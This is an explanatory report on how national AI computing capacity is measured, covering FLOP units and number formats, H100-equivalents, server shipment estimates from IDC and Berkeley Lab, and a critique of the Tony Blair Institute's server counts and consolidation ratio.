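# Measuring national AI computing capacity: server counts, accelerator counts and FLOP totals

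## What national AI computing capacity means and the units used for it

National AI computing capacity is the amount of hardware a country can use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it is in data centres, in computers full of chips made for AI arithmetic. There is no agreed international statistic for it. The available figures come from market researchers, think tanks, customs records and company accounts. Some are totals of computers, some of chips, and some of arithmetic operations per second.

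The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, wrote in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) that standardised measures of this capacity "remain a policy gap". Governments wanted to know how much AI computing capacity they had, how much they needed and how they compared with other countries. Even the people running the machines often had no figure for their capacity. Of the 118 people who completed the OECD's survey, 27% measured it, and 31% neither measured it nor had the tools to.

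An earlier article, the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*, asked nearly the same questions and held that no government leader could answer them. Its authors, Saurabh Mishra and Keith Strier, reviewed forty national AI plans and found a strikingly low average of 269 words on computing out of 23,202. Strier chaired the OECD's task force but was also a vice president at Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, so he had an interest in governments planning to buy more.

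Planners want an estimate of national AI computing capacity because different aims need different hardware. Training a very large model takes a few big systems, while spreading AI through universities and small firms takes many modest ones, an approach the OECD describes in Thailand and Indonesia. Export officials need estimates to judge the effect of their controls. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nobody can judge the effect of those restrictions without estimating the computing capacity China has despite them. Forecasters also want estimates because they treat computing power as one of the main inputs to new AI models.

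### Servers, CPUs and accelerators

A server is a computer that runs programs for many users over a network, usually from a rack in a data centre. Its central processing unit (CPU) is a general-purpose chip with up to a few hundred cores, each of which can run any program, one instruction after another. This design suits work such as running databases, websites and payrolls.

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying large grids of numbers. Each number in the resulting grid is a sum of products that does not depend on the other results, so a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units can calculate thousands of results at once. Such a chip is called an accelerator, or AI chip. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing images, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

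A general-purpose server has CPUs and no accelerators. An AI server has accelerators, often eight of them, and CPUs that send them work. CPUs can also run AI programs themselves. The OECD cites one large cloud company's estimate that its business customers spent about 40% of their AI computing money on CPU-based machines. But that estimate dates from 2022 or earlier, before chatbots came into wide use, and developers train nearly all large models on accelerators.

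### FLOP, FLOP/s and number formats

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures an amount of arithmetic, such as the total used in a training run, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures a rate, such as the speed of a chip, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. A chip that runs at 989 trillion FLOP/s for a full day performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The rate is commonly written "FLOPS", which can cause confusion. The OECD confuses the amount with the rate in its blueprint, where it gives the arithmetic needed to train a model in "floating-point operations per second". Large capacity totals are usually given in petaFLOPS (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) or exaFLOPS (10¹⁸ FLOP/s).

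The rate on a chip's data sheet is its peak performance: what it would do if every arithmetic unit had work at every tick of the clock. Real programs fall short, because the units wait for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on AI hardware, uses "utilization" for the share of the peak that a program reaches:

achieved FLOP/s = peak FLOP/s × utilization

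At 40% utilization, for example, the chip above does about 396 trillion FLOP/s. Supercomputer operators test the rate their machines actually reach, and the TOP500 ranking lists each machine's theoretical peak (Rpeak) beside the rate it reached on a standard set of equations (Rmax). National totals for AI hardware are mostly sums of peaks, because anyone with a data sheet and a chip count can compute one, and nobody can observe how busy a whole country's machines are. Peak FLOP/s also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter too for running finished models.

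A bigger source of confusion is the number format, which is how many bits (binary digits) the chip uses to hold each number. Longer numbers are more precise but take more memory and circuitry. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits. Neural networks still work with a good deal of rounding, so developers have moved from 32 bits to 16, then to 8 and sometimes 4. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the chip's calculation rate.

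Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, shows how far one chip's number can move. These are the peak rates in Lockwood's reference notes on the chip, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s):

| Number format | H100 peak, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 34, or 67 on its matrix units |
| 32-bit | 67 |
| 16-bit | 989 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 |

The fastest figure is 59 times the slowest. The leap between 32 and 16 bits is much larger than the rule of thumb predicts because the H100's matrix units, the circuits that do most of its AI work, take 16-bit numbers but not full 32-bit ones. (They do accept a trimmed 32-bit format, TF32, at 495 TFLOP/s.)

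Nvidia's specification page lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 for 8-bit numbers. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its computing cluster, explains that these figures are "with sparsity". They are double the "dense" rate because the chip can skip half the multiplications if the developer has first set two of every four numbers in the network to zero. Most models do not meet that condition, so the dense rate is the fair one to use.

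The rate assumed for each chip can make a published FLOP total misleading. The supplement to *AI Sovereignty and National Power*, which models countries' computing resources, counts each H100 as 4 petaFLOPS, a rate that matches only the sparse 8-bit figure. At that rate, xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, at the size the supplement assumes, has a total of 1,120 exaFLOPS. At the dense 16-bit rate, the same hardware has about 280 exaFLOPS.

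Newer chips stretch the range further. Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs, the 2026 generation, and rates it at 160 exaFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, 700 with 8-bit numbers and 2,000 with 4-bit numbers. So two countries could report exaFLOPS totals twelve times apart and own identical hardware. (US export rules try to even this out by multiplying a chip's rate by the bit length, a measure with the name total processing performance.)

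### H100-equivalents

One way to avoid the problem is to fix the format once and express everything as a number of familiar chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* dataset does this with the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's dense 8-bit peak ÷ the H100's dense 8-bit peak)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because leading laboratories now use 8-bit formats widely. It argues that another format would usually give similar ratios, since most chips speed up by the same factor when they use shorter numbers.

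Rubin is an exception, and probably an important one, since it is the current generation. Calculated from Nvidia's figures for the 40,000-GPU data centre, one Rubin equals about 4 H100e with 16-bit numbers and nearly 9 with 8-bit numbers. A country that buys a lot of them will appear to have about twice as much computing capacity under the 8-bit convention as under the 16-bit one. The H100e is also a peak figure and does not measure utilization. Epoch AI acknowledges that it is "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper".

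### One server, eight accelerators and a rack

Server counts can mislead because the machines counted can differ greatly in capacity, as measured in these units. Examples include a general-purpose server, an AI server with eight H100s, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack in which 72 Blackwell GPUs work as one system.

| Machine | Servers | Accelerators | 16-bit peak, petaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose server | 1 | 0 | 0.01 (assumed) |
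| Server with eight H100s | 1 | 8 | 7.9 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 1 or 18 | 72 | 180 |

The first rate is an assumption, because general-purpose servers vary widely and the newest CPUs, which have matrix units, may reach ten times that rate. The second is eight times 989 TFLOP/s. For the rack, Nvidia advertises 360 petaFLOPS with sparsity, which halves to 180 without it. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis lists 2,500 dense TFLOP/s per GPU, which gives the same total.

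The first two machines each count as one server, but the one with accelerators can do about 790 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as the other, or about 80 times as much if the CPUs are ten times faster than assumed. A country with 10,000 general-purpose servers and no accelerators would have a theoretical total of 100 petaFLOPS, less than a single rack of accelerators.

The Nvidia rack has 18 compute nodes, each with two CPUs and four GPUs, so one statistician may count it as one system and another as 18 servers.

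Counting accelerators is much better than counting servers, but it misses the differences between generations. The rack has nine times as many GPUs as the eight-H100 server but can do about 23 times as much arithmetic per second. Adding up FLOP/s captures that difference, but a national total doesn't show how much of the hardware can work together. The OECD points out that ten separate supercomputers are not equivalent to one large one with the same total FLOP/s, because a single job cannot run across all ten.

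### Stock and flow, and whose capacity it is

Some figures describe deliveries in a period, a flow, and others describe what is in place at one date, a stock. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page has an example of a flow: Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. For something close to a stock there is Epoch AI's total of roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the five largest designers up to the end of 2025. The link between the two is simple:

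stock now = stock a year ago + deliveries − retirements

Retirements are hard to track because owners rarely announce them. Epoch AI leaves them out, reasoning that growth has been so fast that old chips hardly matter. This is a reasonable approximation for computing power. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if it had always grown at that pace, the last two years' deliveries would make up 84% of all the capacity ever shipped. The argument is weaker for a count of chips, where an old chip counts as much as a new one, and weaker still for ordinary servers, whose numbers grow far more slowly. Chips also take time to go from delivery to use, so even a perfect shipment record somewhat overstates working capacity.

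The word "national" is also ambiguous. If an American company owns a data centre in Ireland and rents its chips to a firm in Kenya, the capacity could be counted as American, Irish or Kenyan.

- Located capacity: the chips are Irish, because they stand on Irish soil.
- Owned capacity: they are American, because the owner is.
- Accessible capacity: they are Kenyan, for as long as the rental lasts.

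A country's AI computing capacity can reasonably be defined by where the hardware is, who owns it or who designed the chips, depending on the purpose. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* gives reasons to care about location: a nearby data centre responds faster, it may bring local jobs and investment, and a government can enforce its rules on hardware within its borders. Ownership matters more when the question is which country's companies decide who gets the chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, adds the nationality of the company that designed the chips. By that measure, much of the world's capacity is American, even when it is located in other countries.

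Accessible capacity is harder to count than located or owned capacity. Epoch AI's data on chip owners does not show who uses the chips, and most developers of the most advanced models train on chips they do not own. National figures for accessible capacity also cannot be added up to a world total, as figures for located or owned capacity can, because customers in many countries can use the same machine and each country could count it.

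### The gap since 2022

The OECD now collects its *AI compute* data by automatically querying the public interfaces of large cloud companies. The data show which accelerator models customers can rent in each location, but not how many there are, because the companies do not disclose those numbers. The OECD has left measures of scale, such as energy use and data-centre capacity, for future work. In February 2026 it also released the OECD.AI Index (OECD, 2026), which combines many indicators of a country's AI capabilities and is therefore broader than a measure of computing capacity.

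Others who compare countries have had the same difficulty. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (August 2026) reports documented facilities and commitments but does not present them as national totals. The biggest change has been in the supply of unofficial estimates. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched an explorer that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI computing power, which would have been hard to find in 2022. However, it is one research group's model, and no government has adopted it or any other measure as the standard.

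## How server shipments and installed servers are counted

A national server total is nearly always an estimate based on sales, because nobody counts the machines in a country's data centres. Market research firms estimate how many servers manufacturers deliver to each country every quarter. Adding up several years of deliveries, leaving out servers old enough to have been retired, gives an estimate of the number in use. Every step involves assumptions, and the firms keep many of theirs private.

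The best-known source of server shipment data is the Worldwide Quarterly Server Tracker from International Data Corporation (IDC), an American market research firm. Its data go back to 2003. Gartner, Omdia and the Taiwanese firm DIGITIMES produce rival estimates.

### From sales to a national total

IDC's clients get a database of market sizes, market shares and forecasts by country and type of server. IDC compiles it with "proprietary tools and research processes" (Seminara and Fernandez, 2025, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 61% During the Third Quarter of 2025*), so outsiders cannot repeat the work.

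One of the fuller public descriptions of how analysts count units comes from a customer. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, explain how it works for accelerators. They are researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government research centre that buys IDC's data to estimate electricity use. Analysts start with what server manufacturers report about current and planned production. They compare this with data on chip factories' supply and investment and on the production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Then they ask people in the industry to check their assumptions. They also work backwards from money:

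units = estimated revenue ÷ assumed average price

If the assumed price is 10% too low, the count comes out 11% too high.

Custom chips such as Google's TPUs are especially hard to count because their manufacturers usually report all custom-chip revenue as a single sum, and the companies that install the chips rarely disclose how many they have.

Assigning these chips to countries is harder still. IDC estimates custom-chip shipments only for the whole world, and it uses the world total as its figure for the United States. Smith and colleagues note that Google rents out TPUs in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan, but they found no data with which to correct the figure. Custom chips made up 27% of the roughly seven million accelerators in their US total for 2024, or about 1.9 million chips, all assumed to be in the United States. For these chips, the US figure is closer to a count of what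 American companies own than of what is located in the country.

The estimates also change a lot between editions. Berkeley Lab has bought several editions of IDC's chip data, and the latest forecasts for 2030 shipments are up to 50% lower than the earlier ones. IDC also lowered its GPU figures for 2023 and 2024 after those years had ended.

### Adding up the installed base

To turn shipments into an installed base, the Berkeley researchers assume that every server works for a fixed number of years, L, and then goes out of use. The installed base is then a simple sum:

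installed base now = total shipments over the last L years

A hypothetical country buys the same number of general-purpose servers every year and doubles its purchases of AI servers each year.

| Year | General-purpose servers shipped | AI servers shipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 2022 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 2023 | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 8,000 |
| 2025 | 100,000 | 16,000 |
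| 2026 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| **Installed base, four-year life** | **400,000** | **60,000** |
| **Installed base, six-year life** | **600,000** | **63,000** |

Raising the assumed life from four years to six increases the estimated number of installed general-purpose servers by half, from the same shipments. The number of AI servers rises by only 5%, because most are new enough to count under either assumption. A national total made up mostly of general-purpose servers therefore depends heavily on a lifetime that nobody has measured well.

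In practice, servers also go out of use at different ages. Smith and colleagues cite reports that some accelerated servers last only one to three years, and other reports that Google still has eight-year-old TPUs in full use.

### Berkeley Lab's count of American servers

The best-documented national example is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, written after Congress asked for an update on how much electricity data centres use. The report multiplies the number of servers by the power each one draws. IDC's data show that 2.8 to 3.4 million servers shipped in the United States each year from the mid-2000s to 2016. With an assumed server life of 4.4 years, these shipments gave an installed base of 14 million in 2014.

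The researchers then lengthened the assumed server life to 5 years in 2020 and 5.7 years by 2023, based on trends at the largest data centres and figures from Omdia and IDC. In the 2026 update, Smith and colleagues estimated that 16.3 million servers were installed in 2018 and 30.9 million in 2024.

A good part of that increase comes from the longer lifetime. If the researchers had kept the lifetime at 4.4 years, the 2024 total would have left out about 1.3 years' worth of shipments from 2019 and 2020. Annual shipments in those years were somewhere between 3.4 million, the mid-2010s level, and 6.5 million, the 2022 level, so the longer lifetime accounts for roughly 4 to 8 million of the 14.6 million added servers. The longer lifetime may well be right, but someone who compares the two totals without knowing about the change will overestimate how many servers Americans bought.

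Smith and colleagues estimate the number of AI servers from the number of chips. They take IDC's estimate of GPUs shipped to the United States and divide it among servers with two, four or eight GPUs, using Omdia's estimates of which machines sell. For custom chips, they assume an average of six per server before 2026 and five afterwards. They estimate that more than 1.5 million accelerated servers shipped in 2024, and that 4.2 million of the 30.9 million installed servers are accelerated.

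The count of AI servers is a count of chips divided by an assumed number of chips per server. Using the chip count directly would be better for measuring AI capacity, because the division adds an assumption and loses information. In a server count, a server with two modest GPUs counts the same as one with eight H100s.

The researchers also tested the lifetime of accelerated servers, which they set at five years. With four years instead, their forecast for 2030 falls from nearly 19 million AI servers to 16 million. (They include some machines that have only CPUs but extra memory and networking for AI work, so their "AI server" is a slightly wider category than a server with accelerators.)

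A total server count can reveal little about AI. In the same reports, American shipments were above 6.5 million in 2022 and 5.9 million in 2024. IDC may have revised the 2022 figure since, but a reader could not tell from these totals that companies were buying H100s in bulk during those years.

### What statistical offices collect

Berkeley Lab, a government laboratory, bought its data on server shipments from a private firm, which suggests that no suitable official count existed.

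Statistical offices mostly record the monetary value of servers rather than their number. They publish the value of imports and exports, under trade codes that do not always separate servers from other computers, and the value of factory output and business investment in computer equipment. National accountants estimate the stock of this equipment by much the same method as the Berkeley researchers, adding purchases and subtracting what has worn out or left service, but they measure its monetary value, usually for computers as a whole.

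Business surveys typically ask firms what they spend on hardware or whether they use cloud services, but not how many servers they run, which accelerators those servers contain or how heavily the servers are used. The European Union now requires larger data centres to report, mainly on their energy use.

### What counts as one server

IDC defines a server as "a multiuser computing device that accesses and delivers services via a network". Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record*, give the longer version of the definition, with a list of typical parts: one or more processors, a motherboard, memory, storage, an operating system, power supplies and network connections. IDC then sorts servers into three groups:

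- Non-accelerated servers have no accelerator built in.
- GPU servers have a GPU built in.
- "Other accelerated" servers have a custom chip, such as a TPU, or a chip whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after manufacture.

IDC counts a server as non-accelerated if its user buys accelerators separately and installs them. If a university fits GPUs into 200 ordinary servers, for example, IDC counts none of them as accelerated. The effect on the world total is probably small, because the biggest buyers order complete machines. It could be larger in a country where most buyers are small, but IDC publishes no estimate of it.

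Racks are a bigger problem, because IDC does not say publicly whether it counts Nvidia's 72-GPU NVL72 as one server or as 18, one for each compute node. IDC (2026) sells a taxonomy for $7,500 that has entries for "Rackscale servers" and "Unit recognition". The contents list of the 2024 edition had no rackscale category.

Smith and colleagues state that they count each node as one server, so an NVL72 is 18 servers with four GPUs each. There is some indirect evidence that IDC counts the same way. In the IDC data they use, rack-scale machines made up over 4% of the servers shipped in the United States in 2025. Even at the 2024 volume of 5.9 million, 4% is about 236,000 machines. But a January 2025 forecast, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025*, put worldwide shipments of GB200 NVL72 racks that year at only 25,000 to 35,000. Those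 racks contain 450,000 to 630,000 nodes, enough to account for the US figure, whereas the number of whole racks is less than a sixth of it. This is an inference, since the forecast was early and left out other rack designs, but only a very large error would reverse it.

Server totals depend heavily on whether each rack or each node counts as a server. Thirty thousand racks with 18 nodes each are 30,000 servers by the first rule and 540,000 by the second. Counting nodes can also raise the number of AI servers without any increase in GPUs, because 72 GPUs make nine servers in eight-GPU machines but 18 in an NVL72 rack, where each node holds four. Smith and colleagues assume that 55% of the most advanced GPUs went into four-GPU servers in 2024 and that all of them will by 2030. If so, the number of AI servers will grow faster than the number of GPUs in them.

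### IDC's second quarter of 2026

IDC's figures for April to June 2026 show how differently units and revenue can move. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, report that GPU-server revenue rose 28.1% from a year earlier while the number of GPU servers fell 10.8%. They do not publish the number of servers itself, but anyone can derive it by dividing revenue by average price:

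$87.4 billion ÷ $170,200 ≈ 0.51 million GPU servers

For non-accelerated servers, the revenue is what remains after subtracting both accelerated groups from the total:

$166.3 billion − $87.4 billion − $27.5 billion = $51.4 billion

$51.4 billion ÷ $13,000 ≈ 4 million non-accelerated servers

In the table, an asterisk marks a derived figure. The others are IDC's own, some of them rounded.

| | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Change |
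|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers: revenue | $68.2 billion* | $87.4 billion | +28.1% |
| GPU servers: average price | $118,600 | $170,200 | +43.6% |
| GPU servers: units | 0.58 million* | 0.51 million* | −10.8% |
| Non-accelerated: revenue | $33.1 billion* | $51.4 billion* | +55%* |
| Non-accelerated: average price | $9,800 | $13,000 | +33.5% |
| Non-accelerated: units | 3.4 million* | 4.0 million* | +16.7% |
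| Other accelerated: revenue | $8.1 billion* | $27.5 billion | +237.6% |

The same calculation is impossible for the "other accelerated" group, which includes servers with TPUs. IDC gives neither an average price nor a change in units for this group, and the rounding errors are too large to work out its count from the total. The derived count therefore leaves out the fastest-growing group of AI machines.

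Excluding that group, there were nearly eight non-accelerated servers for every GPU server. If each GPU server matched a machine with eight H100s, at 7.9 petaFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, and each non-accelerated server reached 0.01 petaFLOPS, the half-million GPU servers would still have about a hundred times the total peak performance of the four million others. If the CPUs were ten times faster, the ratio would be about ten.

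Buyers can also get more computing power when the number of GPU servers falls. One node of a GB200 NVL72 has a 16-bit peak of about 10 petaFLOPS, compared with 7.9 for the eight-H100 machine. A buyer who bought 10.8% fewer machines but switched from H100 servers to these nodes would get about 13% more capacity.

Some non-accelerated servers also support AI. AI agents carry out tasks by running programs and searching files, which takes a lot of CPU processing. In August, DIGITIMES's *產銷調查：供料限制箝制出貨力道 3Q26全球伺服器將季增2.8％* (2026) described cloud companies shifting more of their purchases towards CPU-based machines for this reason. AI can therefore account for part of a rise in ordinary servers, but the tracker has no category that would show how much.

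The firms also disagree about the total number of servers shipped. Gartner's *Market Share* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) puts worldwide shipments in the second quarter of 2025 at 2.94 million. IDC's figures for the same quarter imply at least 3.9 million, a third more, without the "other accelerated" group. For the second quarter of 2026, DIGITIMES's figures imply almost 4.9 million, while IDC's imply about 4.5 million, again without that group. The firms may define servers or count racks differently, but they do not publish enough detail to explain the gap.

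Short-term forecasts are also unreliable. In August, DIGITIMES expected shipments to pass five million for the first time in the third quarter. In November, *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* (Lee and Li, 2026) reported DIGITIMES's forecast of 4.89 million for the fourth quarter, up 5.5% from the third. That implies about 4.6 million in the third quarter, some 7% below the August forecast, unless DIGITIMES changed how it counts between the two forecasts.

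### Why revenue is not a substitute

Measuring revenue partly avoids these problems, but it still understates the computing capacity of AI servers. Revenue doesn't depend on whether a rack is counted as one server or 18, and it gives more weight to expensive AI machines. At IDC's average prices, one GPU server counts as much as 13 non-accelerated ones, but a machine with eight H100s can do at least 80 times as much arithmetic as a non-accelerated server.

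The greater difficulty is that prices can rise without any increase in computing power. According to Stolarski and colleagues, vendors attribute the 2026 price increases mainly to the cost of memory and storage chips and to the rationing of scarce components. The two main kinds of chip are DRAM, a computer's working memory, and NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off. Memory prices were indeed rising, which supports the vendors' explanation even though they might prefer to blame their suppliers. TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) reported a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that DRAM contract prices would rise another 13% to 18% in the third quarter.

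When the price of a GPU server rises, it is hard to separate the cost of memory from the cost of better chips. Non-accelerated servers are a useful comparison because they contain no accelerators, and their average price still rose by a third. At the previous year's prices, the same four million servers would have brought in about $38.5 billion instead of $51.4 billion. Higher prices therefore added nearly $13 billion, which is half of China's server revenue for the quarter. Some of that may have paid for richer configurations.

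The distortion can appear within three months. Worldwide server revenue rose 35.7% between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to IDC, while shipments rose only 3.8%, according to DIGITIMES. The two firms count differently, so the comparison is rough, but their methods are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Higher prices and a shift towards more expensive machines probably explain most of it.

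IDC expects server revenue to keep growing faster than shipments. Its *Servers Market Insights* (2026) forecasts that revenue will grow 54% in 2026 and shipments only about 12%, which implies an average price about 38% higher. IDC attributes the difference to both richer configurations and component costs, but does not say how much each contributes. It expects memory prices to keep rising until at least the second half of 2027. Properly deflating server revenue would require a price index for servers of constant computing power, which IDC's public figures do not include.

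Vendors can also receive revenue well before the servers add usable capacity. Stolarski and colleagues describe buyers securing parts and complete servers further in advance to guard against shortages and higher prices. Power, cooling and building readiness increasingly limit how fast buyers can put AI systems into use. Some servers sold in 2026 may therefore sit idle for months.

This makes IDC's national shares harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, the United States had $112.2 billion of server revenue (67.4% of the world total) and China had $26.4 billion (about 16%). *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reported $79.6 billion (64.9%) for the United States and $19.2 billion (about 16%) for China in the previous quarter. China's share had been almost a fifth in the third quarter of 2025.

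These are shares of one quarter's spending on all servers, at the prices each country's buyers paid. The American figure is about 4.3 times the Chinese one, but this would be the ratio of new AI capacity only if a dollar bought the same amount of AI computing in both countries. It probably doesn't, since US export controls restrict which accelerators Chinese buyers can get, and the mix of AI servers and ordinary ones may differ as well.

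## The Tony Blair Institute's ranking of countries by installed servers

Market research firms sell most of their national server figures, but the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023) made a few public. The institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, advises governments. It commissioned Omdia to audit 55 countries on 25 indicators, including the number of installed servers.

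techUK (2022), a trade body for British technology companies, carried an early description of the project as a "National Compute Index". The institute defined compute as the ability to store, process and transfer data at scale, a definition that the World Bank later adopted. It pointed out that this was broader than the OECD's focus on AI. A server count suits the broad definition fairly well, since storing and sending data is much of what ordinary servers do. It suits AI much less well, and within a year the institute had begun to doubt it too.

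### Indicators and weights

The 25 indicators fall into seven categories. Besides supercomputers and data centres, they cover undersea internet cables, power cuts, investment in quantum computing and the supply of software engineers.

The follow-up, the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024*, covers 67 countries. The institute dropped seven indicators that were closely correlated with others or had little influence on compute, and added four: growth in the number of servers, demand for AI skills, availability of clean energy and energy independence. If nothing else changed, the index has 22 indicators.

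Neither report gives the weight of servers in its main text; both put the full method in a separate annex. If the 22 indicators were weighted equally, installed servers would make up less than 5% of a country's score, and the three server indicators together (installed servers, growth in their number and growth in revenue) would make up about 14%. But the institute mostly ranks countries on one indicator at a time, so weights do not affect results such as the UK's third place for installed servers.

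The 2024 steering committee included people from Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle, Fujitsu and Graphcore, which all sell chips, computers or cloud services. Their involvement is a reason for some caution about the advice to invest more, but it matters less for the server counts, which came from Omdia.

### The server count

In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute put the United States at 29.3 million installed servers and China at 15.8 million. The American figure is close to Berkeley Lab's estimate of 30.9 million for 2024. However, Berkeley Lab based its server lifetimes partly on Omdia's figures, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than a match between fully independent estimates would be.

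The table shows some of the changes that the Tony Blair Institute reported a year later. An asterisk marks a derived figure.

| | Installed servers | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.7 million | down from 2.95 million (−8.2%) |
| Japan | under 2.7 million* | −200,000 |
| Finland | about 300,000* | +39,000 (+15%) |
| Mexico | not stated | +39.6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | about as many as Spain | +25.8% |

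The UK ranked third, behind the United States and China, so Japan can have had no more servers than the UK. Japan must therefore have lost at least 7% of its servers. Finland's total assumes that the 39,000 new servers were a net increase.

Europe and North America had 60% of the world's installed servers and 17% of its population. They had about seven times as many servers per person as the rest of the world. The institute presents this as evidence of a digital divide, and for ordinary computing it probably is.

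The report also gives a "global average" increase of 14.6%. This is almost certainly an average of national growth rates that gives Rwanda the same weight as the United States. The world total can hardly have risen by 14.6%, because growth was much slower in most of the countries with the most servers. Among the top 20, no high-income country's server count rose by more than 8%, and China's fell. The counts for four middle-income countries (India, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia) rose by 12% to 17%.

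### When fewer servers mean more capacity

The Tony Blair Institute did not take these growth rates as a sign that poorer countries were catching up. It argued that countries with many data centres but little spare space or power were replacing large numbers of general-purpose servers with fewer AI servers. As this continued, it said, "the number of servers will become a less useful indicator" of advanced computing power, and buying fewer servers might even be a sign of strength.

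The institute cites an executive at the chip company AMD, who described customers replacing 15 old servers with three new ones and using the power they saved for AI servers. AMD sells the new chips, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the mechanism is sound. The new ordinary servers take over the work of the old ones, and the AI servers add to that capacity.

Suppose a data centre replaces 1,500 old servers with 300 new ones that do the same work, then adds 20 machines with eight H100s each. Its server count falls by 79%, to 320. If each old server had a peak of 0.01 petaFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, as assumed earlier for a general-purpose server, the data centre's total peak rises from 15 to about 173 petaFLOPS.

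Under the same assumption, the 250,000 servers Britain lost would have had a combined peak of 2,500 petaFLOPS. About 320 servers with eight H100s each, or some 2,500 GPUs in total, would replace that capacity. If the lost CPUs were ten times faster, it would take about 3,200 such servers. Microsoft alone ordered 462,000 H100s and H800s (a related Nvidia chip) in 2024. A count given in millions of servers and rounded to the nearest 50,000 is too coarse to show an addition of 320 servers, or even 3,200.

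The 320 machines could replace 250,000 ordinary servers only for AI arithmetic. They could not run the payrolls, shops and hospital records that those servers handle. A country that loses ordinary servers without replacing them loses capacity for that kind of work, even if its total FLOP/s goes up.

Slow growth rates also don't prove that replacement is happening. Rich countries already have a lot of servers, so their totals would probably grow slowly even without it. The institute used a ratio of two forecasts, but to tell replacement from a slowdown it needed evidence about which kinds of servers each country was buying.

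### The server consolidation ratio

The Tony Blair Institute defines its "server consolidation ratio" as follows:

consolidation ratio = forecast growth in server revenue (%) ÷ forecast growth in server units (%)

Both are average yearly rates over the next five years. In a growing market, a ratio above 1 means forecasters expect the average price to rise. The institute takes a high ratio to mean that a country will buy a few expensive AI servers, and a low one to mean that it will keep adding cheaper machines.

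Switzerland, Ireland and the Netherlands all have ratios above 10. Japan has 3.75, just behind Singapore and South Korea, and the UK has 3.11.

The idea is reasonable, but dividing one growth rate by another causes trouble. Some invented forecasts show how:

| Revenue growth | Unit growth | Ratio | Implied growth in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4% | 3 | 7.7% |
| 12% | 1% | 12 | 10.9% |
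| 12% | 0.1% | 120 | 11.9% |
| 12% | 0% | undefined | 12.0% |
| 12% | −1% | −12 | 13.1% |
| 12% | −4% | −3 | 16.7% |
| −15% | −5% | 3 | −10.5% |

As unit growth falls from 4% to 0.1%, the ratio rises fortyfold, although the forecast for the average price hardly changes. When units start to fall, the ratio turns negative. A country that replaced many servers with a few powerful ones, and so bought fewer, would therefore rank below every country that was still expanding. In the last row, a collapsing market in which buyers want fewer and cheaper machines has the same ratio as the healthy market in the first row.

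The ratio can also rank growing countries wrongly. Finland's forecast revenue growth was 44% a year. The institute calls Finland's forecast unit growth unusually high for a rich country but does not give the figure in the text. If unit growth were 15%, the ratio would be 2.9 and the average price would rise by 25% a year. A country with revenue growth of 11% and unit growth of 1% has a ratio of 11, but its average price rises by only 10% a year. By the institute's reading, the second country is the one moving to AI servers, even though the first is moving to expensive machines faster and buying more of them.

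Calculating the growth in average price directly would avoid these faults:

growth in average price = (1 + revenue growth) ÷ (1 + unit growth) − 1

It would not solve the problem of inflation, which affects both measures. If a country buys 1% more servers each year, all of the same model, and the price of that model rises by 10% a year, its ratio is 11. The country would join Switzerland, Ireland and the Netherlands even if it bought no AI servers.

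Something like this happened in the second quarter of 2026, when memory costs pushed up server prices. IDC's figures for that quarter give non-accelerated servers a ratio of 3.3, which is higher than the UK's. GPU servers, whose revenue rose while their numbers fell, have a ratio of −2.6. These ratios use actual one-year changes instead of five-year forecasts, but the formula is the same, and it scores ordinary servers higher than AI servers even though it is meant to detect AI servers.

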